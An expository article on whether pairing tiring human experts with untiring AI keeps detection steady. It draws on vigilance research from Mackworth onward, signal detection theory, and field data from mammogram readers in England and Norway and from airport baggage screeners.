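# Human–AI complementarity and the decline of human attention over time

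## The argument for pairing a tiring human with an untiring machine

Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. The idea appeals most where people watch for rare events, such as cancers on X-rays or faults in an automated plant. As time passes, people doing this work often detect fewer of the events or respond to them more slowly, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A computer program does not get tired, so it seems natural to pair it with a person and expect steady work from the two.

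A radiologist is two hours into a session of reading screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that women without symptoms have every few years. At the average pace that Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) measured in England in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, she has read about 100 women's images since her last break. Roughly 10 in every 1,000 women in that study had cancer, so on average she has seen one case of cancer. She judges the next woman's images clear. Her software then marks a region that it rates as highly suspicious, and she has to accept or reject the suggestion. Does this kind of help keep detection as good in the third hour as in the first? And do the radiologist and the software together find more cancers than the software alone?

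### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling targets from non-targets, supplies the terms. The hit rate is the share of real targets that a detector reports; medicine calls it sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the detector wrongly reports as targets. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. Every detector, human or machine, also has a decision threshold: how much evidence it requires before it reports a target. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well the detector separates targets from non-targets, whatever its threshold:

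d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A detector that guesses has a d′ of 0.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and a reader's hit rate drops from 80% to 70% as her time on task (the time or number of cases since her last real break) grows. The drop can happen in two ways.

| Per 1,000 women | Fresh reader | Later, with a stricter threshold | Later, with poorer discriminability |
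|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers reported (hits) | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cancers missed | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| False alarms | 40 | 19 | 40 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 950 | 971 | 950 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 4.0% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

With the stricter threshold, the reader separates cancers from healthy tissue as well as before but is more reluctant to call women back. She misses one more cancer and spares 21 healthy women further tests. With poorer discriminability, she misses the same cancer without sparing anyone further tests. Hit rates alone cannot distinguish these two changes, which need different remedies. Telling the reader to be less strict could reverse the change of threshold, but it could not restore lost discriminability.

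The figures are invented, though the 80% is close to the English data, where screening found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years. Two experts examined every woman there, so the English rate reflects a pair of readers rather than one. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when so few women have cancer. The fresh reader classifies 958 of the 1,000 women correctly, while someone who cleared every woman without looking would classify 990 correctly but miss every cancer.

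### Three standards that people confuse

"AI helps the tired reader" can mean at least three things. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone (P > H, where P is the pair's performance and H is the human's). Compensation means that P falls less than H between the start of the session and the end, so it concerns the change in performance rather than its level. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either member alone (P > max(H, A), where A is the AI's performance).

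Suppose the reader's hit rate when working alone falls steadily from 80% to 60% over two hours, while the AI's stays at 80%. Suppose also that false alarm rates are the same throughout, since otherwise a pair could raise its hit rate just by lowering its threshold. Four pairs would then have the following results for augmentation and complementarity, based on each pair's average hit rate over the session.

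| Pair | Hit rate at start | Hit rate after two hours | Augmentation | Compensation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80% | 80% | yes | yes | no |
| Gains a little throughout | 85% | 65% | yes | no | no |
| Gains a lot throughout | 95% | 75% | yes | no | yes |
| Gains most when the reader is tired | 92% | 88% | yes | yes | yes |

The pair that always follows the AI performs steadily, but its human contributes nothing, and the hospital would find the same cancers without her. If the AI's constant hit rate had been 60%, a reader who always followed it would show no decline but would do worse than she does without it. The pair that gains a lot throughout beats both members on average, but by the end of the session it finds fewer cancers than the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity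 as a yes-or-no property relative to a particular set of cases, so the answer can change depending on which hour's cases are included.

Researchers have several names for the strictest standard, which is that the team outperforms both of its members. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) calls it "complementary team performance", and *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it "synergy". Vaccaro and her colleagues also explain how this standard gets confused with augmentation. Many studies measure only augmentation, which is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But most people who speak of the promise of human–AI teams assume that the team will beat both members, because otherwise one would simply use the better one. On average, the teams in the experiments they reviewed achieved augmentation but not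 complementarity. Malone told MIT Sloan that this finding surprised the researchers most.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed two medical studies, one showing augmentation and the other complementarity. Radiologists judging knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. This is augmentation, because the AI improved their accuracy, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. This is complementarity, because together they did better than either alone. Each figure is an average over all cases, so neither study can be used to test for compensation.

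### The argument and its premises

The argument for this pairing predates modern AI. A 1951 report on the future of air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed what people and machines each do better, and included repetitive, routine tasks among the machines' strengths. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes Jordan's 1963 summary that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same contrast between AI, which performs consistently but can make catastrophic errors, and experts, who handle complex cases well but become less reliable with fatigue.

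Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. Human detection falls with time on task.
2. The AI's detection does not.
3. The AI catches what the tiring human misses.
4. The AI's presence does not reduce what the human contributes.
5. The pair combines its two judgements so that the correct one usually prevails.

Therefore the pair's performance stays level.

The conclusion is only about compensation, and it would follow from just a steady AI and a reader who always defers to it. The last three premises are needed to show that the human still adds something. They also have to hold almost completely for the pair's performance to stay level. Suppose the reader's own hit rate falls by 20 percentage points and the AI marks four fifths of the additional cancers she misses. If she accepts every correct mark, the pair's hit rate falls by 4 points. If she accepts only half of those marks, it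 falls by 12.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, human detection may not decline over time. Norman Mackworth's experiments with Royal Air Force observers made the decline famous, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues detected no drop in the rate at which 360 experts found cancers over as many as 200 consecutive cases in ordinary clinical work. If a reader's detection does not decline, the AI has no decline to offset, although it may still raise her hit rate.

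Software does not tire, but its hit rate can change when the images change, for instance after a clinic replaces its X-ray equipment. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic criticism of leaving people to supervise machines, Bainbridge (1983) asked who would notice when an alarm system had stopped working properly.

Pairing a tired human with a steady AI helps only if the two miss different cases. Suppose the human reader finds 6 of 10 cancers and the AI finds 8. If the reader also missed both of the cancers the AI missed, together they find 8, and the reader adds nothing. If they missed none of the same cancers, together they find all 10. Hit rates alone are not enough to tell which is the case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues that calls for identifying a concrete source of complementarity,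 such as access to different information, before assuming it exists.

There is some evidence from mammography that the errors of humans and AI overlap only partly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which AI detected 20–40% of the cancers that radiologists had missed at screening but that experts could see or suspect on the old images in retrospect. However, this figure covers misses at any point in a session, and the argument for pairing depends on AI catching the ones that come with fatigue.

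Critics objected early to the assumption that the human works as well with the AI as without it. Dekker and Woods, among the critics de Winter and Dodou discuss, rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can add together. They argued that a new machine changes what its users are good and bad at, often in unforeseen ways. A radiologist who expects the software to find the small lesions may search for them less carefully. Her hit rate from before the software arrived would then overstate what she contributes to the pair.

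Campagner and colleagues give a precise condition for how the pair must handle disagreements. Among disagreements settled in the human's favour, the AI must be wrong more often than right, and the same must hold for the human among those settled in the AI's favour. They prove that if the pair never overturns a judgement on which both members agree, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. By a count from the published data, the radiologists in the knee study kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements and were right in only 46% of those 440. The endoscopists were right in 79% of the disagreements in which they kept their own answer. The two studies' results differed chiefly because of this, and not because of the quality of the AI, which was more accurate in the knee study.

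### Four ways to arrange the work

The argument's weakest point depends on whether the human or the machine looks first and which of them makes the final decision. The Fitts report distinguished four roles for the human, from none under fully automatic control to primary control with the help of good displays. Most current proposals fall into four other arrangements.

In one arrangement, the radiologist reads each case first, and the AI alerts her only if she judges an examination normal that it rates as highly suspicious. She therefore at least forms her own view before she sees an alert. Eisemann and colleagues studied German software that works this way, and some of the study's authors work for its maker, Vara. Among 260,739 examinations in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Fewer than one in five accepted alerts ended in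 a diagnosis, so rejecting an alert may well be correct, and the acceptance rate does not show how often radiologists made the right decision.

The AI can also serve as a second reader. Most organised European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting or an arbiter usually settles their disagreements. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI system, for all or some cases. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* surveyed 47 Swedish breast radiologists, of whom 21 preferred this option and 14 preferred adding AI to the existing two readers. If the human reads without seeing the AI's result, the AI has less opportunity to influence her. But a programme that replaces a radiologist needs evidence that the human–AI pair matches two humans, not just that it outperforms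 one.

In factories, cockpits and, more recently, software work, the AI often acts and the human reviews. This reverses the argument for pairing them, because the human, who tires, now backs up the machine, which doesn't. The important measure is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. The Fitts report urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, held more bluntly that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She also asked on what grounds a human can overrule a computer that makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough.

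Some of this has reappeared with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reported that their attention often drifted while the agent worked. Some let it drift deliberately on tasks they thought unimportant, and others did not notice at the time. These are self-reports and don't measure what share of errors people caught. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests signs of declining attention that an employer could track, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

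Finally, the human and the machine can divide the cases. The German software tags examinations that it rates as highly unsuspicious, and these made up 59% of the AI group. Radiologists still read them, but a programme could leave them to the machine. Radiologists would then read fewer examinations, and a higher proportion of those would show cancer. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group were in tagged examinations, so prevalence in the rest would be about 16 per 1,000, compared with 6 per 1,000 in the whole group.

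Zhang and colleagues go further and let the division depend on how much work the human has already done. Their system sends hard cases to a fresh expert and shifts work to the AI as the expert's workload grows. In their tests, dividing the cases beat both the AI alone and the human alone. But the experts were simulated, and the researchers chose the fatigue curve themselves (in one version accuracy climbs from 90% to 100% and then falls towards 70%). They also assumed that cases handled by the AI added nothing to the human's fatigue. The tests show how to exploit a decline when its shape is known, but they don't establish whether real experts decline in that way.

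## How detection falls during long watches in the laboratory

Research on how detection falls with time on task began during the Second World War, when radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips that revealed German submarines. The observers had trained for a long time and had good reason to try hard, but according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the National Academies, they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his main experiment in 1948.

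### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's observers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white dial in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo gives 12 in half an hour, so between one movement in 100 and one in 150 was a skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

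Performance dropped sharply after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the watch. Observers who took a break recovered fully. Other laboratories later found losses of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) history of the field's first 75 years, reproduces curves from three of them, all with about 30 targets an hour. In one, the hit rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

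Mackworth also tried to keep his observers alert. In one version of the task, they had to listen for a telephone call while they watched. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall. It came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, and they immediately did much better. In another version, they also watched a board that showed an aircraft approaching a danger zone, and Mackworth warned them to expect more skips once it arrived. The warning had no effect. Since it urged the observers to pay attention without interrupting them, the telephone call probably helped because it was an interruption. Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline.

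Responses also slow down. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a similar clock and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they missed more skips and took longer to respond to the light. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

### Discriminability, threshold or lapses

A falling hit rate can come from poorer discriminability, a stricter threshold, or lapses of attention, when the observer is not judging the display at all. Early studies disagreed about which of these happens. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that only the threshold changed, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of discriminability.

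In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. His listeners heard a sound 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. In one task, the sounds were bursts of noise, and listeners had to detect a tone hidden in some of them. In the other, the sounds were tones, and listeners had to detect slightly louder ones by comparing each tone with a standard held in memory. Hits and false alarms fell in both tasks at both speeds, as happens when listeners adopt a stricter threshold. Discriminability fell only when listeners compared from memory at the faster pace.

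A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues suggested that loss of discriminability was much more common than it had seemed. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the discriminability score in the last part of the watch from the score in the first part, then divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The median result was 0.55, and a few very large declines pulled the average up to 0.73. These drops are sizeable relative to the noise in the experiments, but they can't be converted into a number of missed targets.

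Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many such losses of discriminability are not real. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. If people then adopt a stricter threshold, hits fall but false alarms barely can, so the calculated d′ drops even when discriminability has not changed. To test this, they asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and to these similar words, the threshold became stricter but discriminability held steady. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature. Thomson's objection is strongest for short, easy tasks. It cannot explain Parasuraman's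 result, because his listeners did make false alarms and rated their confidence in every judgement.

In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method, varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported a target at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter threshold shifts the curve sideways, and poorer discriminability makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who is not attending misses even obvious targets. They found all three changes. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to data from a large earlier study, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for lost discriminability. The title of a newer paper by McCarley's group, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing "but not sensitivity". The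 stricter threshold is therefore the best-established part of the vigilance decrement. The new method has strengthened the case for lapses and weakened the case for lost discriminability.

All of these changes can be very small. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds four new readings appeared, and people pressed a key if the set looked malicious. One set in five was malicious. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, with a lot of overlap. The researchers analysed data from 180 people, who each watched for 12 minutes.

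The hit rate was only 1 percentage point lower in the last four minutes than in the first four, a difference small enough to be chance. But the model showed changes whose effects roughly cancelled out. The share of trials on which people had lapsed rose from about 5% to 7%, and during lapses they became less likely to guess that a set was malicious. Meanwhile, their estimates of the average reading became slightly more precise, perhaps through practice. Their threshold did not change, which the researchers suggest was partly because the instructions had given people a number, 500, to judge against. Radiologists have no such number when they decide whether a shadow looks suspicious enough.

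### Conditions that enlarge the decline

Twelve minutes is a short watch, and in most monitoring work targets are rarer than one case in five. Gyles and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, who also used numbers but made no more than 2% of the displays targets. In that experiment, the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the rarity of targets may not explain the whole difference between the results.

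Other evidence suggests that low prevalence makes the threshold stricter over time. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%. The threshold became stricter during the session, more so when targets were rare, while discriminability did not fall. In 1978 Craig proposed a reason, based on an analysis of 30 published studies. People tend to report more targets than there are at first, then adjust their responses to match the number they encounter. If so, part of the vigilance decrement comes from learning rather than tiredness, and the decrement should be smaller in someone who already knows how rare the targets are.

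A faster pace of events can also increase the loss of discriminability, depending on the task. See and colleagues estimated this loss for rates between 5 and 60 events a minute. When people compared physical features such as brightness with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace to 1.0 at the fastest, in the same units as the 0.73 average. When they compared digits or letters that were all on the screen, it rose to 0.5. But a faster pace slightly reduced the predicted loss when people compared physical features that were all on the screen or compared symbols from memory.

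The role of memory is less certain than Parasuraman's work suggests. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) gave 57 students a 40-minute task in which 40 of 1,200 pairs of coloured letters were targets. Half the students could judge each pair from the screen alone, while the others had to remember which combination counted as a target. The researchers first adjusted how long the letters stayed visible to suit each person. Accuracy then fell equally steeply in both groups. When the researchers counted any answer slower than 1.5 seconds as a miss, the memory group did worse throughout, because remembering took longer, but its decline was still no steeper.

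An eye tracker showed one way the students' errors arose. As the session went on, they looked at both letters less often and took longer to respond after looking. Their discriminability also appeared to fall slightly. However, the researchers measured this with A′, and simulations by McCarley and colleagues in 2021 showed that A′ can drop when only the threshold moves. The students' thresholds had become much stricter by the end, so the apparent loss may be partly or wholly an artefact.

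Faint or blurred targets can bring the decline on quickly. In 1983, Nuechterlein and colleagues asked people to spot the digit zero in a stream of blurred digits, and performance began to fall within five minutes. In a 1995 study by Mouloua and Parasuraman, people looked for lowercase letters among capitals, and the decline was greater when the relevant letters were surrounded by distracting ones or appeared away from the centre of vision. Detection can also suffer when targets are easier to see, as Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of discriminability at every level of difficulty they tried, with d′ ranging from 1 to 3.

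Whether the target stays visible may matter more for medical images. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain in view. A skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment, while a lesion stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Her targets are rare, as in the laboratory tasks, and often faint, but she sets her own pace and can look again. The laboratory loss of 10 or 20 points therefore can't be assumed to apply to her work, and the cancer detection rate did not measurably fall among the English mammogram readers.

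### Four explanations and what they imply for AI help

Psychologists have offered many explanations of the vigilance decrement. Four of them make different predictions about what happens when a machine takes over part of the watching. The predictions in the last column follow from each explanation, not from experiments with AI.

| Explanation | Why performance falls | Expected effect of AI help |
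|---|---|---|
| Underload | There is too little to do, so arousal drops | Makes the decline steeper if the person has even less to do |
| Depleted resources | Continuous effort uses up mental capacity | Makes the decline shallower by reducing the effort |
| Mindless responding | Answering "no target" becomes automatic | Depends on whether the AI removes routine cases or adds routine approvals |
| Opportunity cost | Other things come to seem a better use of attention | Makes the decline steeper if the person's own checking seems pointless |

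The underload account fits the monotony of these tasks and the effects of stimulants. Caffeine reduces the decline even in jumping spiders, whose detection drops over about 12 minutes much as people's does. But people find vigilance tasks demanding. Participants in the network task rated their mental effort at 80 out of 100. The underload account also does not easily explain why a faster pace makes the decline worse in some tasks.

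The depletion account predicts the high effort ratings and the effect of speed. Its main difficulty is explaining how quickly people recover. Mackworth's observers improved as soon as the telephone message arrived, and Jenkins's needed only 30-second interruptions, which seems too short a time to restore a used-up capacity. The network task results are also hard to explain by depletion, because discriminability did not fall on the trials when people were attending. Thomson and colleagues proposed a variant in 2015 that avoids some of these problems. In their account, the capacity stays the same, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, and more of it goes to their own thoughts.

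According to the mindless-responding account, people answer so many non-targets in the same way that they stop examining each one. Gartenberg and colleagues, summarizing the evidence, note that declines are larger with monotonous tasks, absent-mindedness and brain injury. The account explains less well why performance also declines on complex tasks that never become automatic. It would also have to explain why people find an automatic activity so tiring.

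The opportunity-cost account treats the decline as a change of priorities. Someone who has watched for an hour and seen almost nothing may find her evening plans more rewarding to think about, even though she could still do the task. Two recent studies support this view. According to Lupiáñez and colleagues, Drody's and Schwartzman's groups found that greater motivation and interest reduced both the drift towards other thoughts or media and the fall in performance. But motivation cannot fully explain the decline, because wartime radar crews had good reason to find submarines and still missed them.

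Experiments that compare these accounts rarely favor one clearly. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people do a simulated driving task and a target-detection task simultaneously for about 12 minutes. The depletion account predicted a decline when targets came quickly, and the underload account predicted a decline when they came slowly. The opportunity cost account predicted that one task would improve while the other got worse. The results varied with the measure and the pace, and the researchers concluded that all three accounts were partly right. Drawing on the wider literature, Klein and Feltmate also expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that differ from task to task.

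If so, the effect of AI will depend on which part of the work it takes over. If effort causes the decline in attention, leaving the plainly normal mammograms to software should help the radiologist. Cancers would also be more common among the images she still reads, so she should become more willing to report one if Craig is right that people match their responses to the number of targets they meet. If software instead does all the searching and she only waits for alerts, she would have as little to do as someone supervising a partly automated car. Her attention would then fall faster than it would with no help, if the underload account is right.

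How much an alert helps also depends on which component has changed. An alert that sends the radiologist back to an image can make up for a lapse, since she can still recognise the cancer once she looks properly. If her threshold has become too strict, a mark on the image may supply the extra evidence she now requires. But if she has lost discriminability, she will also be worse at telling the software's correct marks from its false ones.

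### Whether training can remove the limit

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue that no one can maintain perfect vigilance, however well trained or motivated. They note that attention rises and falls several times a second, in step with rhythms in the brain. Brain networks that support mind-wandering alternate with those that support the task, and the chemical systems that keep people alert also fluctuate. They conclude that employers should stop relying on training or willpower and should instead have machines do routine monitoring and people interpret what the machines find.

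Sharpe and Tyndall discuss several apparent exceptions to the decline. Elite soldiers have kept up high performance for longer than usual after intensive training, and experienced Buddhist monks can limit mind-wandering for long periods. Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, reduces the decline even in people who have slept well. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that such people manage their attention better, but that researchers who look closely still find lapses. Comparisons with other animals also suggest that biology plays a part. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which dolphins, which can sleep with half the brain at a time, detected target sounds for at least 120 hours without a break.

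The evidence suggests that nobody attends perfectly, but it does not show that performance must decline over time. A person whose attention flickers several times a second will miss some targets, but if it flickers no more in the third hour than in the first, she has no vigilance decrement. The brain rhythms that Sharpe and Tyndall describe are present from the first minute, so they cannot by themselves explain why Mackworth's observers got worse after half an hour.

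The way they treat the exceptions also makes their claim hard to test. If any improvement short of perfection counts as better management of a fixed limit, no realistic training result could count against the claim. Laboratory results suggest that the limit is less fixed than their conclusion implies. Feedback and short interruptions can remove much of the decline, and people watching for malicious network activity showed hardly any decline over 12 minutes. In a 1984 study by Warm and colleagues, people detected more targets over time when the rule for spotting them was complicated, although later experiments did not reproduce this.

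These results concern the design of the task more than the training of the observer. Training can raise the hit rate from the start of a watch without slowing its decline, so researchers would need to compare trained and untrained people over the same long watch to find out how training affects the decline.

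## Whether trained professionals decline at work

Testing whether professionals detect less as they work requires a very large number of cases. If an expert sees one cancer in every hundred women, a day of her work shows almost nothing about how many she misses. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used a year of records from the English breast screening programme, starting in 2012. The records covered 360 experts and 1,069,566 women, and the programme's software logged the time of every decision. The researchers counted any gap of at least 20 minutes without a decision as a break, and measured time on task by how many women's images the expert had read since the last break.

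### Mammogram readers in England

The hit rate did not change significantly over 200 women. The recall rate, the share of women whom the expert wanted to call back for further tests, fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% by the 40th woman, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is 28,400 women. The researchers regard these extra recalls as unnecessary, so they conclude that experts become more accurate as a session goes on. Experts also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman to 64.4 by the 20th and 55.1 by the 200th.

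In one arm of the trial, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and recall rates and reading times fell for both. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from differences between the women whose images were read early and late, rather than from a change in the experts. The same falls appeared when the researchers analysed only sessions of at least a given length, which suggests that they did not arise because the experts who read long sessions were fast readers who recalled few women. The researchers also left out 52,886 women whose images the expert had not read in the intended order, since readers sometimes put difficult cases aside, but including these women made no difference.

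Each expert chose when to stop, though, so only experts who felt able to go on reached a 150th case in a session. The results can't show what would happen if an employer made everyone read 200 cases in a row.

"No significant change" is also consistent with a modest decline. In the study's statistical model, the estimated detection rate falls from 7.1 cancers per 1,000 women for the second case in a session to 6.4 for the 200th. Given the margin of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%. The estimate also depends on how long a gap must be to count as a break. If only gaps of eight hours or more count, the rate falls from 7.0 to 6.9, and if gaps of ten minutes count, it rises slightly.

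The trial, published in 2016, tested for a decline by having the second reader work backwards through randomly chosen batches. Both readers normally go through a batch of about 35 women in the same order, so if attention fades, both are tired when they reach the last women. According to Medical Xpress' *Breast cancer detection rates of mammogram readers don't decline over time* (2016), the researchers had expected accuracy to drop towards the end of each batch. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) report in *Fatigue in radiology* that reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found. The odds ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 1.06.

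This is good evidence against a sharp decline within a batch, which takes about 40 minutes at the average pace. It is weaker evidence about longer sessions, because many experts read several batches without a break. If a reader is tired throughout her fourth batch, changing which end she starts from won't reveal it.

### A small fall in Norway and a stricter threshold

Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as they read further into a batch of mammograms. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 148 radiologists' 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women. The estimated hit rate was 88.6% for the tenth case in a batch, 86.9% for the 100th and 82.4% for the 300th.

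These hit rates are overstated, because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had marked it as suspicious, which leaves out cancers that both overlooked. Part of the fall may come from the order of the cases. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 among the first three cases in a batch and 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. The researchers suspect that colleagues sometimes told a radiologist about worrying images, which she then read first. They left the first three cases out of their estimates, but radiologists may also have been warned about some later cases, and a warned radiologist is less likely to miss the cancer.

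Even so, the Norwegian and English results are more alike than their conclusions suggest.

| | England, 2nd case | England, 200th case | Norway, 10th case | Norway, 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 64% | 89% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 4.0% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| d′ | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The English hit and false alarm rates are calculated from the model's estimates, assuming that about 10 in every 1,000 women had cancer, as in the whole study. The d′ values come from the usual formula. In both countries, hits and false alarms fall together while d′ stays level, which suggests a stricter threshold. A threshold shift large enough to explain the drop in English recalls would reduce the number of cancers detected by about as much as the model estimates. That reduction is too small for the study to confirm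 or rule out.

Recalling fewer women as a session goes on is a fairly good trade-off. At the start, English experts find one cancer for every seven women they recall. By the 200th case, they recall 14 fewer women per 1,000 and, if the estimate is right, find 0.65 fewer cancers, or one fewer for every 22 women spared a recall. The women they stop recalling are mostly those with slight or doubtful signs. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many needless recalls one is prepared to accept to find a cancer.

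The effect of breaks also suggests a moving threshold. English experts recalled about 4.9% of women at the start of the working day and 4.7% when they started again after a gap of 20 minutes or more, and in both cases the rate then fell. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already found an early drop at a single centre, where seven readers recalled more women among the first ten cases after a break than among the next ten. A short break seems to reset the threshold partway. This is hard to reconcile with Craig's idea that people become stricter as they learn how rare the targets are, because English readers examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and already know how rare cancer is, yet their recall rate rises again after each break.

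Taylor-Phillips and colleagues prefer a model that Jeremy Wolfe and others developed to explain why people miss rare targets. In addition to the decision threshold, the model has a second threshold that sets how long a reader searches before giving up. Both thresholds could shift during a session, which would explain the faster reading. Norwegian radiologists spent a median of 35 seconds on the tenth case and 23 seconds on the 150th. Backmann and her colleagues estimate that this speedup accounts for 17% of the fall in cancers found. English readers took longer over each case, so speeding up may have harmed their detection less.

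### Baggage screeners at airports

Airports measure hit rates at work with software that inserts the image of a fake weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time, a figure that seems to come from vigilance experiments rather than studies of baggage screening.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial at an international airport in which 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others worked for about 20. The two groups detected 85.5% and 85.7% of the fake threats. But the screeners on long sessions could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Hit rates also varied so much between individuals that a trial this small could easily miss a difference of 4 percentage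 points between the groups.

Within the long sessions, the hit rate held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time when bags came quickly. The researchers cite a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez, who studied an airport where screeners worked for up to half an hour. When screeners examined more than 5.4 bags a minute, they detected 94% of fake threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace, their hit rate did not fall.

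A much larger study did find a tiny decline at ordinary workloads. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 test images that 1,482 screeners had examined in sessions of 5 to 25 minutes. A one-standard-deviation increase in time on task reduced the odds of detecting a fake threat by 2.6%. For a screener who detects 87% of fake threats, that is a loss of about 0.3 percentage points. The decline was steeper when bags came quickly, and equally steep in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and beside the noisy queue.

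As the session went on, screeners took less time when they missed a threat, but about as long as before when they found one. This is consistent with giving up the search sooner. But neither study recorded false alarms, so it is unclear whether screeners set a stricter threshold for reporting a threat or became worse at telling threats from harmless items. In the longer sessions, screeners sent fewer bags for a manual search as time passed, which fits a stricter threshold.

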